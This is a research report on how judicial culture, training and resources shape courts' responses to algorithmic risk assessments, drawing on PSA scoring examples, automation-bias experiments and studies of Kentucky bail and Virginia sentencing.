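# How judicial culture, training and resources affect courts' ability to resist algorithmic influence

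## What would it mean for a court to resist an algorithm?

Algorithmic tools in court are formulas or computer programs that give judges information, advice or text for a decision. The most familiar kind in criminal cases is the risk assessment instrument, which uses facts about a defendant to score the chance that they will miss a court date, be arrested again or be convicted again. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a 2020 survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, which found dozens of different algorithms in American criminal justice and at least one in every state. People still make the final decision almost everywhere, but this protects defendants only if judges can tell when a tool is wrong and do something about it.

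In this report, resisting an algorithm means rejecting its errors while keeping what it gets right. A court does not resist well if it ignores every recommendation, because it loses the good advice with the bad, or if it accepts whatever the tool suggests.

### Scores, recommendations and drafts

A score predicts what a defendant is likely to do, while an algorithmic recommendation suggests an action, such as release without money bail. To turn a score into a recommendation, somebody has to decide how much risk is too much, a value judgment that data can't settle. Albright describes a spectrum with four positions: the judge has no algorithm, the judge sees a prediction, the judge sees a prediction and a recommendation, or a rule based on the algorithm determines the outcome. Most disputes about courts concern the two middle positions, and researchers often fail to distinguish between them.

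Kentucky shows why risk predictions should be distinguished from recommendations. Its judges already had access to risk predictions when, in June 2011, the state began recommending that they set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The state did not change how it calculated risk. Albright estimates that the recommendation by itself raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% among cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Her explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it rather than bear it alone.

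AI-drafted text is a newer form of influence on courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judging, lists document summaries, transcription and document assembly among the uses that courts have adopted or considered. A generative system can also write part of a ruling, and the text may contain hallucinations (false content, such as a citation to a case that does not exist). A draft supplies reasons as well as a result, and its errors are harder to count than those of a prediction. Court records show whether a defendant came back for trial, but no comparable record shows whether an opinion was legally correct.

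### How a points-based instrument works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used American tool for bail decisions. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), which supports courts in using the tool. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide.

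The tool uses nine factors covering age, the current charge, criminal history and past court attendance. Each factor carries a whole number of points, so a clerk could add them up by hand. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the full tables. In a hypothetical case, police have arrested a 30-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one old misdemeanour conviction and three missed court dates, two of them in the past two years.

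| Factor | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | – | 0 | – |
| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No prior felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No prior violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| Two missed dates in past two years | 4 | 2 | – |
| One missed date longer ago | 1 | – | – |
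| No prior sentence to incarceration | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Result | 6 out of 6 | 4 out of 6 | No violence flag |

The recommendation comes from a separate table, the release conditions matrix, in which local officials match each pair of scores to a suggested level of supervision. In Boone County, Missouri, this defendant falls into release level 3, which means weekly check-ins, according to Boone County Adult Court Services' *Public Safety Assessment (P.S.A.) Reference Card*. In the undated matrix in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the same scores lead to risk level 5 and a detention hearing. A judge in New Orleans could therefore accept every number in the table above and still reject the recommended detention hearing.

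The Boone County card also lists the rate behind each score. A person with the worst possible score for missing court, 6 out of 6, is still 60% likely to appear, so a judge who takes that score to mean "will not come back" has misread the tool.

Errors can enter well before the judge sees anything. Staff must score the PSA from administrative records alone, not from what the defendant tells them. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) gives rules for unclear records. For example, staff leave out an out-of-state charge if nobody can establish whether it is still pending. The manual also excludes a missed court date if the person was in jail at the time. Suppose the invented defendant was in another county's jail on one of his two recent dates and the clerk overlooked this. His correct total for missing court is then 5 points, which gives a score of 5, and his score for a new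 arrest stays at 4. In New Orleans the correction moves him from a detention hearing to release with intensive supervision. In Boone County it changes nothing, since both pairs of scores lead to level 3. The effect of a mistake therefore depends on the local matrix as well as the tool.

Even an instrument scored without error predicts only moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, with values between 0.64 and 0.73 for the area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy. This is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend or miss court than to one who did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges know things that the instrument does not record, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, to use the review's examples. Judges can also be distracted by things that do not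 affect the instrument's score, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. A judge may therefore have good or bad reasons to depart from a score.

### A century of advisory formulas

Formulas of this kind are about a hundred years old. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the records of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons and gave each man a point for every favourable factor out of 21, so that parole boards could compare new applicants with past ones. For bail, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) cites the Manhattan Bail Project of the 1960s and the Philadelphia Bail Experiment of the 1980s as early tests of how guidelines affect judges' decisions.

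Sentencing guidelines brought formulas into judges' daily work. The judge or a probation officer combines the seriousness of the offence with the defendant's record and reads off a range. In the US federal courts these ranges were binding from 1987 until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. The guidelines also provided an early test of resistance. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which someone other than the judge had miscalculated the guideline recommendation. The errors shifted sentences in the same direction, even though the judges had the facts of the offence before them.

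The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a scored assessment now common in sentencing and probation, came into use in the 1990s as an alternative to clinical impressions. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* explains that pretrial tools before the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) combined the risk of flight and the risk of new crime into one number, whereas the PSA reports them separately.

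Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most algorithmic instruments in use still rest on classical statistics. They could identify only one working system built on advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board. COMPAS is harder to classify because it is a commercial product whose maker publishes little about how it works. Albright calls it a black-box machine learning model, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it which suggest that it is close to a simple weighted sum. A court that has to judge the tool's output cannot determine from public documents which description is correct.

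### How judges can go wrong with advice

Automation bias means following a tool, or failing to act because it flagged nothing, when available information shows that it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) divides it into two classes of error. In an error of commission, the judge acts on bad advice, as when she orders a detention hearing for the man with the miscounted court date although his lawyer has just handed up the jail record. In an error of omission, the judge overlooks a danger because the tool did not flag it. Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024) warns judges that the PSA does not predict lethality in domestic violence cases and that police may hold a separate checklist on it. A judge who sees a low score in such a case and never asks for the checklist makes an error of omission.

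Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, rejecting a tool's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with military cadets and members of the public, uses simpler definitions. It counts any acceptance of incorrect advice as automation bias and any rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion. These definitions are convenient in a laboratory, but in court they would label too many judges as biased, since a judge can follow bad advice simply because nothing in the file revealed the problem.

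Selective adherence is following advice when it fits one's prior view or a stereotype and rejecting it otherwise. A judge might accept a high score for a young man from a poor district and explain away the same score for a student. Overall figures can hide this completely, because the two errors may cancel out. Anchoring is the pull of a number seen first on a later judgment. Even a judge who means to decide independently can read "15% likely to be arrested", adjust from 15, and not adjust far enough. Asking judges to commit to a judgment before they see the score does not fully solve the problem, since they may then anchor on their own first guess (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*).

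Noticing an error and correcting it are separate steps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening, and argues that a person can intervene only with both the understanding to see that action is needed and the control to carry it out. A judge may appear to defer to a score she suspects is wrong because she lacks the record to prove it, or because she has the proof but the county has no supervision programme to which she could release the defendant.

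### Two courts with the same adherence

Adherence is the share of cases in which a court's decision matches the algorithm's recommendation. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. We cannot tell whether a court resists an algorithm from how often it overrides the recommendations, as a small example shows.

A tool makes a yes-or-no recommendation in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 200. Two courts each follow it in 700 cases and override it in 300, so adherence is 70% in both.

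| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 660 | 560 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 160 | 60 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 140 | 240 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 40 | 140 |
| Correct decisions | 820 | 620 |

The tool alone would have produced 800 correct decisions. Court A did slightly better than that, and Court B did far worse. Court B's judges did no better than chance. Overriding 300 cases at random would correct 30% of the tool's 200 errors, or 60, and reverse 30% of its 800 correct recommendations, or 240. Court A's judges corrected 80% of the errors and reversed 17.5% of the correct recommendations.

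The arithmetic follows from definitions that Schoeffer and colleagues set out:

- final accuracy = correct adherence + correct overriding
- tool accuracy = correct adherence + wrong overriding

A court's net gain over its tool is the number of correct overrides minus the number of wrong ones, so the court improves on the tool only when more than half of its overrides are right. Court A gains 20 correct decisions (160 minus 140), and Court B loses 180. Court A gains so few, despite being very good at spotting errors, because the tool's right recommendations outnumber its wrong ones by four to one, which gives the court many more chances to override a right one.

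At 70% adherence, the result could have been anywhere from 500 to 900 correct decisions. In a more extreme example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a tool is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, so final accuracy can be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%. The quality worth measuring is what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

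Adherence does not measure influence either. Many defendants are obvious candidates for release, and a judge who releases them agrees with the tool without having needed it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that the final decision matches the tool's recommendation when the person and the tool would have chosen differently. Researchers cannot observe how a judge who used the tool would have decided the same case without it, but they can compare groups of cases decided with and without the tool. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues had court staff give the judge the PSA printout only when the case number ended in an even digit, so the odd-numbered cases show how the same court decides without it.

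The two-court example is simplified. It treats a wrongful detention and a wrongful release as equally bad, which many judges would dispute. It also assumes that somebody knows which 200 recommendations were wrong, and in real courts this is very hard to find out.

### Culture, training and resources

Three features might explain why one court ends up like Court A and another like Court B. Judicial culture is the norms that judges and local courts share about discretion, independence, accountability and how to decide cases properly. Training covers what judges know about the tool, including what its scores mean and where it tends to fail. Administrative resources are the core of a court's institutional capacity, meaning the time, staff, expertise, data and legal powers it has to check a tool and act on what it finds.

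The man with the miscounted court date needs all three. His judge has to know that a date he missed while in jail should not count. Someone has to get the jail record before a hearing that may last a few minutes. And the judge has to regard departing from the printed recommendation, and risking blame for it, as part of the job.

Each factor's effect on a court's resistance is not obvious in advance. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who expect to answer for their decisions examine them more thoroughly, which weakens automation bias. That would make judges who must face voters or give reasons more resistant to algorithmic influence. Yet Albright's account of Kentucky suggests that a judge who fears blame may follow the algorithm's recommendation for protection. Both can be true, depending on whether the public blames judges for careless reasoning or for bad outcomes.

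*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of training and of added confidence scores in other fields as inconsistent. A course that makes judges more suspicious of every score would lead to more overrides and could turn a deferential court into Court B. The benefit of resources is also uncertain, since extra time helps only a judge who has something to check. Without resources, however, oversight may be a formality. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

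## How strong is automation bias, and who is prone to it?

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation, where pilots can check the machine against other instruments and observers can see at once who was right. How often people err by relying on a machine varies widely between experiments. For courts, the conditions behind that variation matter more than any single figure.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

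*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight short flights on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and had to press a button whenever the plane passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six real ones and gave six wrong instructions.

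| Average correct responses | Number of events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid missed the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid caught nearly all of the six events that the aid missed. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of them (errors of omission). They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (errors of commission), and almost a quarter followed all six. They still did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and losing about six where it was wrong. At the same rates of error, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had been wrong on more than about one event in five. The break-even point would be different in a courtroom, where unaided decisions are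 also often wrong.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. This feeling predicted errors better than faith in the aid did. Blind faith does not explain the errors, because the students followed the aid even though they underrated it. They thought it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

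Skitka's next experiment tested remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" next to every instruction, and ordering students to check all of the aid's output made no difference. Explaining automation bias and the two kinds of error did help. Students who received this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce errors of omission, however. Knowing about the bias seems to make people check the instructions they are given more carefully, but not search for problems the aid has not flagged.

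*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), an influential review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's experiment qualifies that conclusion. Training made students less likely to follow wrong instructions, one of the two kinds of error automation bias causes, though trained students still followed more than four in ten of them.

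### Workload, experience and accountability

Parasuraman and Manzey trace complacency to competition for attention. People stop monitoring a machine properly when they are also doing other tasks, as the students were with their joysticks. PSQH's patient safety article *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* draws on this review and a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. According to the article, people tend to choose the path of least mental effort, and complex tasks, heavy workloads and time pressure are likely to strengthen this tendency. People also often assume that technology analyses information better than they can. A judge with a crowded bail list works under most of these conditions.

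Experience offers only limited protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment with the best numbers, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

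| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a court that looked only at ordinary performance would not have noticed the difference between them. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists judged more than twice as many cases correctly as the least experienced, but still got more than half wrong. These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately built up the radiologists' confidence in the suggestions and then supplied errors at a high rate.

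Results from clinical work are less dramatic. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, reports a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. About 10% of cases ended in unnecessary drug treatment. Even a modest rate of automation bias can therefore do serious harm if the tool is used on enough people.

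The evidence on accountability is harder to interpret. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, cites flight simulations in which people who were responsible for their overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional airline pilots, making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. If the pattern is real, a rule that makes judges answer for their decisions will help only where judges already see checking the tool as their job.

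Many of the pilots also remembered warning signs that had never appeared. A judge could likewise sincerely describe a check she did not make, yet courts often rely on a judge's written reasons to show that she considered the evidence independently.

*What is Human in Judgment?* found that its sample from the US Military Academy was less susceptible to automation bias than the general public, and suggests that training in decision-making and in AI explains the difference. But the experiment did not randomly assign people to a military education, so the academy may have selected people who were already harder to mislead. The paper also points out that an army can misuse a good operator, because senior officers decide which systems to adopt and how far to rely on them. A good judge is in much the same position if the county has chosen a poor tool or a severe release matrix.

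Research on professionals who use current AI systems is only beginning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians used an advanced large language model (the type of system behind chatbots) and showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. Fluent, confident prose could cause more bias than a bare number, since it can sound more certain than the answer warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly, and the physicians' experiment shows only that the bias exists with language models.

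### When professionals caught the errors

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced one of the few natural tests of whether professionals notice wrong scores in real work. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them risk scores from 1 to 20, which a program calculated from public records. The fault fed the program wrong inputs, so some families' scores were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* later compared the scores workers saw with the correct ones.

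The tool influenced the workers' decisions. After it arrived, they investigated more of the high-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the total share of cases they investigated stayed at around 45%. But they also used their own judgment. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of families for investigation if the true score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. Social workers who visited the families largely agreed with these decisions. They offered services to more than half of the investigated families in this range whose displayed scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the range.

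The workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. The county flagged the highest scores and required a supervisor's approval to drop those cases. Workers still dropped 34% of the flagged cases, and 43% of those flagged by mistake. Below the top of the scale, there was no clear sign that workers corrected inflated scores. One possible reason is that call workers fear missing a case of abuse more than causing an unnecessary visit. If bail judges behave the same way, they will notice a dangerous defendant with a low score more readily than a safe defendant with a high one, and the errors they miss will keep people in jail.

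Both the call workers and the students in the simulator had correct information within reach, but the call workers may have done so much better because they had more time and experience. The students had about ten seconds to check a gauge while they steered, whereas the call workers had time to open and read the county's records. The call workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* raises the question of whether later recruits, who have never worked without a score, would catch as many errors. As judges who remember bail hearings without an instrument retire, courts face the same uncertainty.

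This evidence is limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. The study also looked back at past decisions, so it could not show which feature of the hotline made the difference. The workers may have been responding to what callers told them without suspecting that the score was faulty, though the result for the families was the same either way.

### Lay people who predict crime

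Laboratory studies of legal decisions use tasks much closer to a judge's, but their participants usually resemble judges much less. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Just over half the participants also saw predictions from a risk assessment instrument that Green and Chen had built to perform about as well as those in use. All the defendants had been released before trial, so the researchers knew whether each had missed court or been rearrested.

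They scored each estimate by its distance from the outcome:

- score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested again and 0 if not, so an estimate of 50% always scores 0.75 and a perfect prediction scores 1. Participants without the tool averaged 0.756, barely above the score for always answering 50%. Those with the tool averaged 0.786, but the tool alone scored 0.807, and most participants would have done better to copy it. The tool also reduced false alarms, meaning high-risk predictions about people who went on to comply, from 17.7% to 14.8%. By itself it would have produced 10.1%.

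Green and Chen then measured how far the tool moved people. For each defendant they calculated:

- influence = (average estimate with the tool − average estimate without it) ÷ (tool's prediction − average estimate without it)

Suppose people without the tool estimate a defendant's risk at 30%, the tool's estimate is 50%, and people who see it estimate 42%. The tool has moved the estimate by 12 of a possible 20 points, so its influence is 0.6. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61, which means that participants gave the tool more weight than their own judgment.

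Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants in a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed their predictions in only 7% of cases when they received algorithmic advice, which seems to suggest a weaker influence. Part of the difference between studies may come from how researchers measure influence. Raising a risk estimate from 30% to 42% is a large influence on Green and Chen's scale, but it would not change a yes-or-no prediction with a 50% threshold. People may also defend an answer they have already given. Algorithmic advice can therefore have a considerable effect on how people see a case even when it rarely changes their decisions.

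Two experiments tested whether COMPAS scores anchor people's judgments of defendants. In the first, 75 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether 40 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, and another 75 did so with the defendants' COMPAS scores. The first group was right 54.2% of the time and the second 51.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time. In the second experiment, the researchers secretly lowered the scores by up to three points for one group and raised them by up to three for another. Participants who saw the lowered scores rated the defendants' risk at an average of 3.88 on the same ten-point scale, while those who saw the raised scores rated the same defendants at 5.96.

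A score can pull people's judgments up or down without making them more accurate. This is bad for a court, because an error in the score affects its decisions while much of the score's useful information does not.

The tool's influence in Green and Chen's experiment also varied with the defendant's race. When the tool gave a higher risk than people would have chosen unaided, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When it gave a lower risk, race made no difference. Participants also predicted a higher risk than the tool did in 30.0% of cases with black defendants and 22.0% of cases with white ones. This second gap arose largely because participants added risk for earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which the tool had already counted and which were more common among the black defendants. A judge who sees a high score and then adds risk for the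 defendant's long record also counts that record twice, and may do so without any thought of race.

Participants knew roughly how much the tool had influenced them, but had little idea of how well they or the tool were doing. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to perform, and their ratings of the tool's accuracy had no significant relation to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. This weakens a common defence of risk assessment instruments, that judges can tell when to rely on them.

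Judges' responses to algorithmic advice may also depend on when they receive it. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people who received advice on every case responded weakly to it and often missed the cases in which it would have helped them most. Those who received advice only when the system expected it to improve their first prediction paid more attention and predicted more accurately. Most courts, by contrast, attach a score to every eligible defendant. According to the paper, people who see an algorithm repeatedly may also absorb its biases into their own judgment, in which case switching the tool off would not fully undo its influence.

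### What carries over to judges

Judges are almost certainly prone to anchoring on algorithmic scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments in which anchors influenced professional judges, who also showed other biases such as hindsight. In the best-known example, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had legal professionals throw a pair of loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who threw a low number chose an average of five months, while those who threw a high number chose eight. A risk score should be at least as hard to disregard as the dice, because it contains relevant information.

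The finding that people cannot improve on the tool applies less well to judges. Green and Chen's participants saw only the five facts that the tool used and the defendant's race and gender, so they had almost no information that the tool lacked. Judges often have such information. But laboratory profiles also leave out the police reports, victim statements and other material that can distract a judge, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether judges do better or worse than lay people once they have the whole file.

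*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* observes that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a right answer already exists, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts, which nobody can check in advance. Bail decisions involve both kinds of judgment. Whether a defendant missed two court dates is a matter of record, and a busy judge may well accept a wrong entry without checking it. Whether he will return to court next month is a forecast, and here the same judge may trust her own impression over a more accurate score. Automation bias and algorithm aversion could therefore both occur in the same hearing.

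Judges also have different motives from the Mechanical Turk workers, who earned a few dollars and knew that nothing would happen to the defendants. Judges have their reputations and sometimes their jobs at stake, and they see the person they may send to jail. They also have to do more than predict. A judge may fully accept a defendant's high risk score and still release the defendant because the charge is trivial. An experiment that rewards only accurate predictions cannot show how often judges make that choice or whether they make it well.

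## Do judges follow algorithmic recommendations?

Court records show how judges respond to algorithms when the defendants are real and a bad decision can have consequences for the judge. The most informative studies come from Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges in all three places often overrode recommendations, but the recommendations still changed some of their decisions.

| | Kentucky | Virginia | Dane County |
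|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Bail | Sentencing | Bail |
| Years of main comparison | 2011–2013 | 2001–2004 | 2017–2018 |
| What judges newly received | A recommendation, on top of risk levels already in use | Risk scores with recommendations | Risk scores with a recommendation |
| Method | Before and after the change; either side of a cut-off | Before and after the change; either side of a cut-off | Random assignment |
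| Number of cases | About 131,000 | About 65,000 | 1,891 |

### Kentucky's advice against money bail

Kentucky judges usually set bail by telephone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer calls the judge and describes the person and the alleged offence, and the judge decides in a few minutes. In the period that Albright studied, officers scored defendants with a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer told the judge the risk level but not the score.

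A new law, House Bill 463, introduced the state's recommendation against money bail in June 2011. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, far more than the 32% in which judges had previously gone without money bail. To match existing practice, the state would have had to limit it to scores below 4 instead of below 14.

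Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom Kentucky made no recommendation. The share of cases without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Judges still demanded money bail in roughly half of the cases in which the state advised against it, but this adherence rate understates the recommendation's influence, because it changed the outcome for about one in seven low- and moderate-risk defendants.

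Her second comparison is between defendants just below and just above the cut-off. A person with 13 points is very similar to a person with 14, but the recommendation applied only to the one with 13. After the law took effect in June 2011, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The gap had been 6.5 percentage points before then, because judges already heard one defendant described as "moderate" risk and the other as "high", and because more of those just above the cut-off had felony convictions. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

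The law also required officers to report the risk level on every call, which had been optional, so some judges may have been responding to hearing the level for the first time. To correct for this, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The label made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points afterwards. If judges always react to the label in the same way, they were using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Allowing for the 20% of cases in which they were not reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Since 16% of defendants just above the recommendation's cut-off avoided money bail, this is a relative increase of 30 to 40%. The estimate applies to cases near that cut-off and is not a share of the 50% rise among all low- and moderate-risk defendants.

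Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge doesn't need an algorithm to see that such a person is low risk, yet the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. The recommendation must have influenced judges in some way other than by informing them about risk.

### Recommendations as protection from blame

Albright's explanation starts from a lopsided system of blame. If a judge demands money bail and the defendant commits a crime anyway, the crime seems to confirm that the judge was right to be strict. If the judge asks for no money and the defendant commits a crime, the judge looks careless. And if the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have behaved well. Her model compares two expected costs to the judge:

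- cost of money bail = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost of jailing someone
- cost of no money bail = chance of misconduct × blame for the misconduct

Suppose that money bail keeps half of defendants in jail and that a judge counts jailing someone as a loss of 1 unit. Misconduct (missing court or a new arrest) after a release without money bail brings a loss of 4 units in blame. The expected loss is then 0.5 with money bail and 4 times the chance of misconduct without it, so the judge requires money bail whenever that chance is above 12.5%. Now suppose the state recommends release, and the judge can point to the recommendation if something goes wrong. If that cuts the blame to 2.5 units, the judge will require money bail only when the chance of misconduct is above 20%. Defendants whose risk is between 12.5% and 20% now avoid money bail, although the judge's opinion of their risk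 hasn't changed.

Public statements suggest that judges think this way. Albright cites a report that New York City judges routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Officials can also face more blame when they depart from a harsh recommendation. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal over the low bail set for a man who later killed, and critics pointed out that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

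The Kentucky data show that the recommendation worked through something other than new information about risk, but they do not prove the blame explanation. The recommendation came from the legislature, so judges may have followed it because they respect the law or because it changed their view of what normal bail is. Having to give even a short reason for an override may also have discouraged some judges from departing from it. Researchers could test the blame explanation by checking whether the recommendation had more influence on judges who were about to face an election.

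The study has other limits. Kentucky had changed its scoring method in March 2011, so Albright had less than three months of comparable data from before the law. She measured the type of bail, not whether defendants left jail, and some people can pay money bail. She did not test whether judges gave the extra leniency to the right people. Kentucky's judges may have been correcting years of excessive caution or releasing people they rightly considered dangerous.

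### Virginia's risk scores at sentencing

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines. The guidelines recommended diversion, meaning a punishment other than jail or prison, for people convicted of nonviolent felonies who had low scores. For sex offenders with high scores, they raised the top of the recommended sentencing range. Judges could disregard both. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but that public safety did not detectably improve and incarceration did not detectably fall.

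An earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), found that nonviolent offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders who scored just high enough for the longer sentencing range received sentences 34% longer than those just below the cutoff. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of the people whom the guidelines recommended for diversion.

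Judges also departed from the scores in consistent ways. The study's appendix (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) compares nonviolent offenders with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge. Young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than older ones, and Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than others. Women, married people and unemployed people received somewhat shorter sentences.

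Judges who were lenient towards young defendants disagreed with the recommendations because of their values. The instrument gave young people high scores because youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less responsible for what they do. They could accept that a 20-year-old was likely to reoffend and still refuse to imprison him. After Virginia introduced the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. According to their published article, full adherence would have reduced incarceration overall, so judges gave up some of the tool's benefits when they overrode it to protect young defendants.

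No comparable principle can justify longer sentences for Black defendants. The racial gap barely changed when Stevenson and Doleac accounted for a second risk score that included race as a predictor, so a difference in reoffending is unlikely to explain it. The gap may reflect selective adherence, but judges may also have known facts about the offences that the data leave out. Virginia's judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly without the tool, so the gap did not originate with it. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores made racial disparities worse, but they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities did grow in the courts where low scores increased leniency most. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges were also more willing to be lenient despite a high score when the defendant was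 white.

The effects on punishment and crime were small. Compared with offenders the policy did not cover, nonviolent offenders became about 1 percentage point more likely to be incarcerated, from a base of 79%, and about 0.8 points more likely to commit another felony within three years, from a base of 19%. Both changes could easily be due to chance. When Stevenson and Doleac widened the comparison to six or eight years of cases, reoffending appeared to rise by about one point, slightly more than chance would normally produce.

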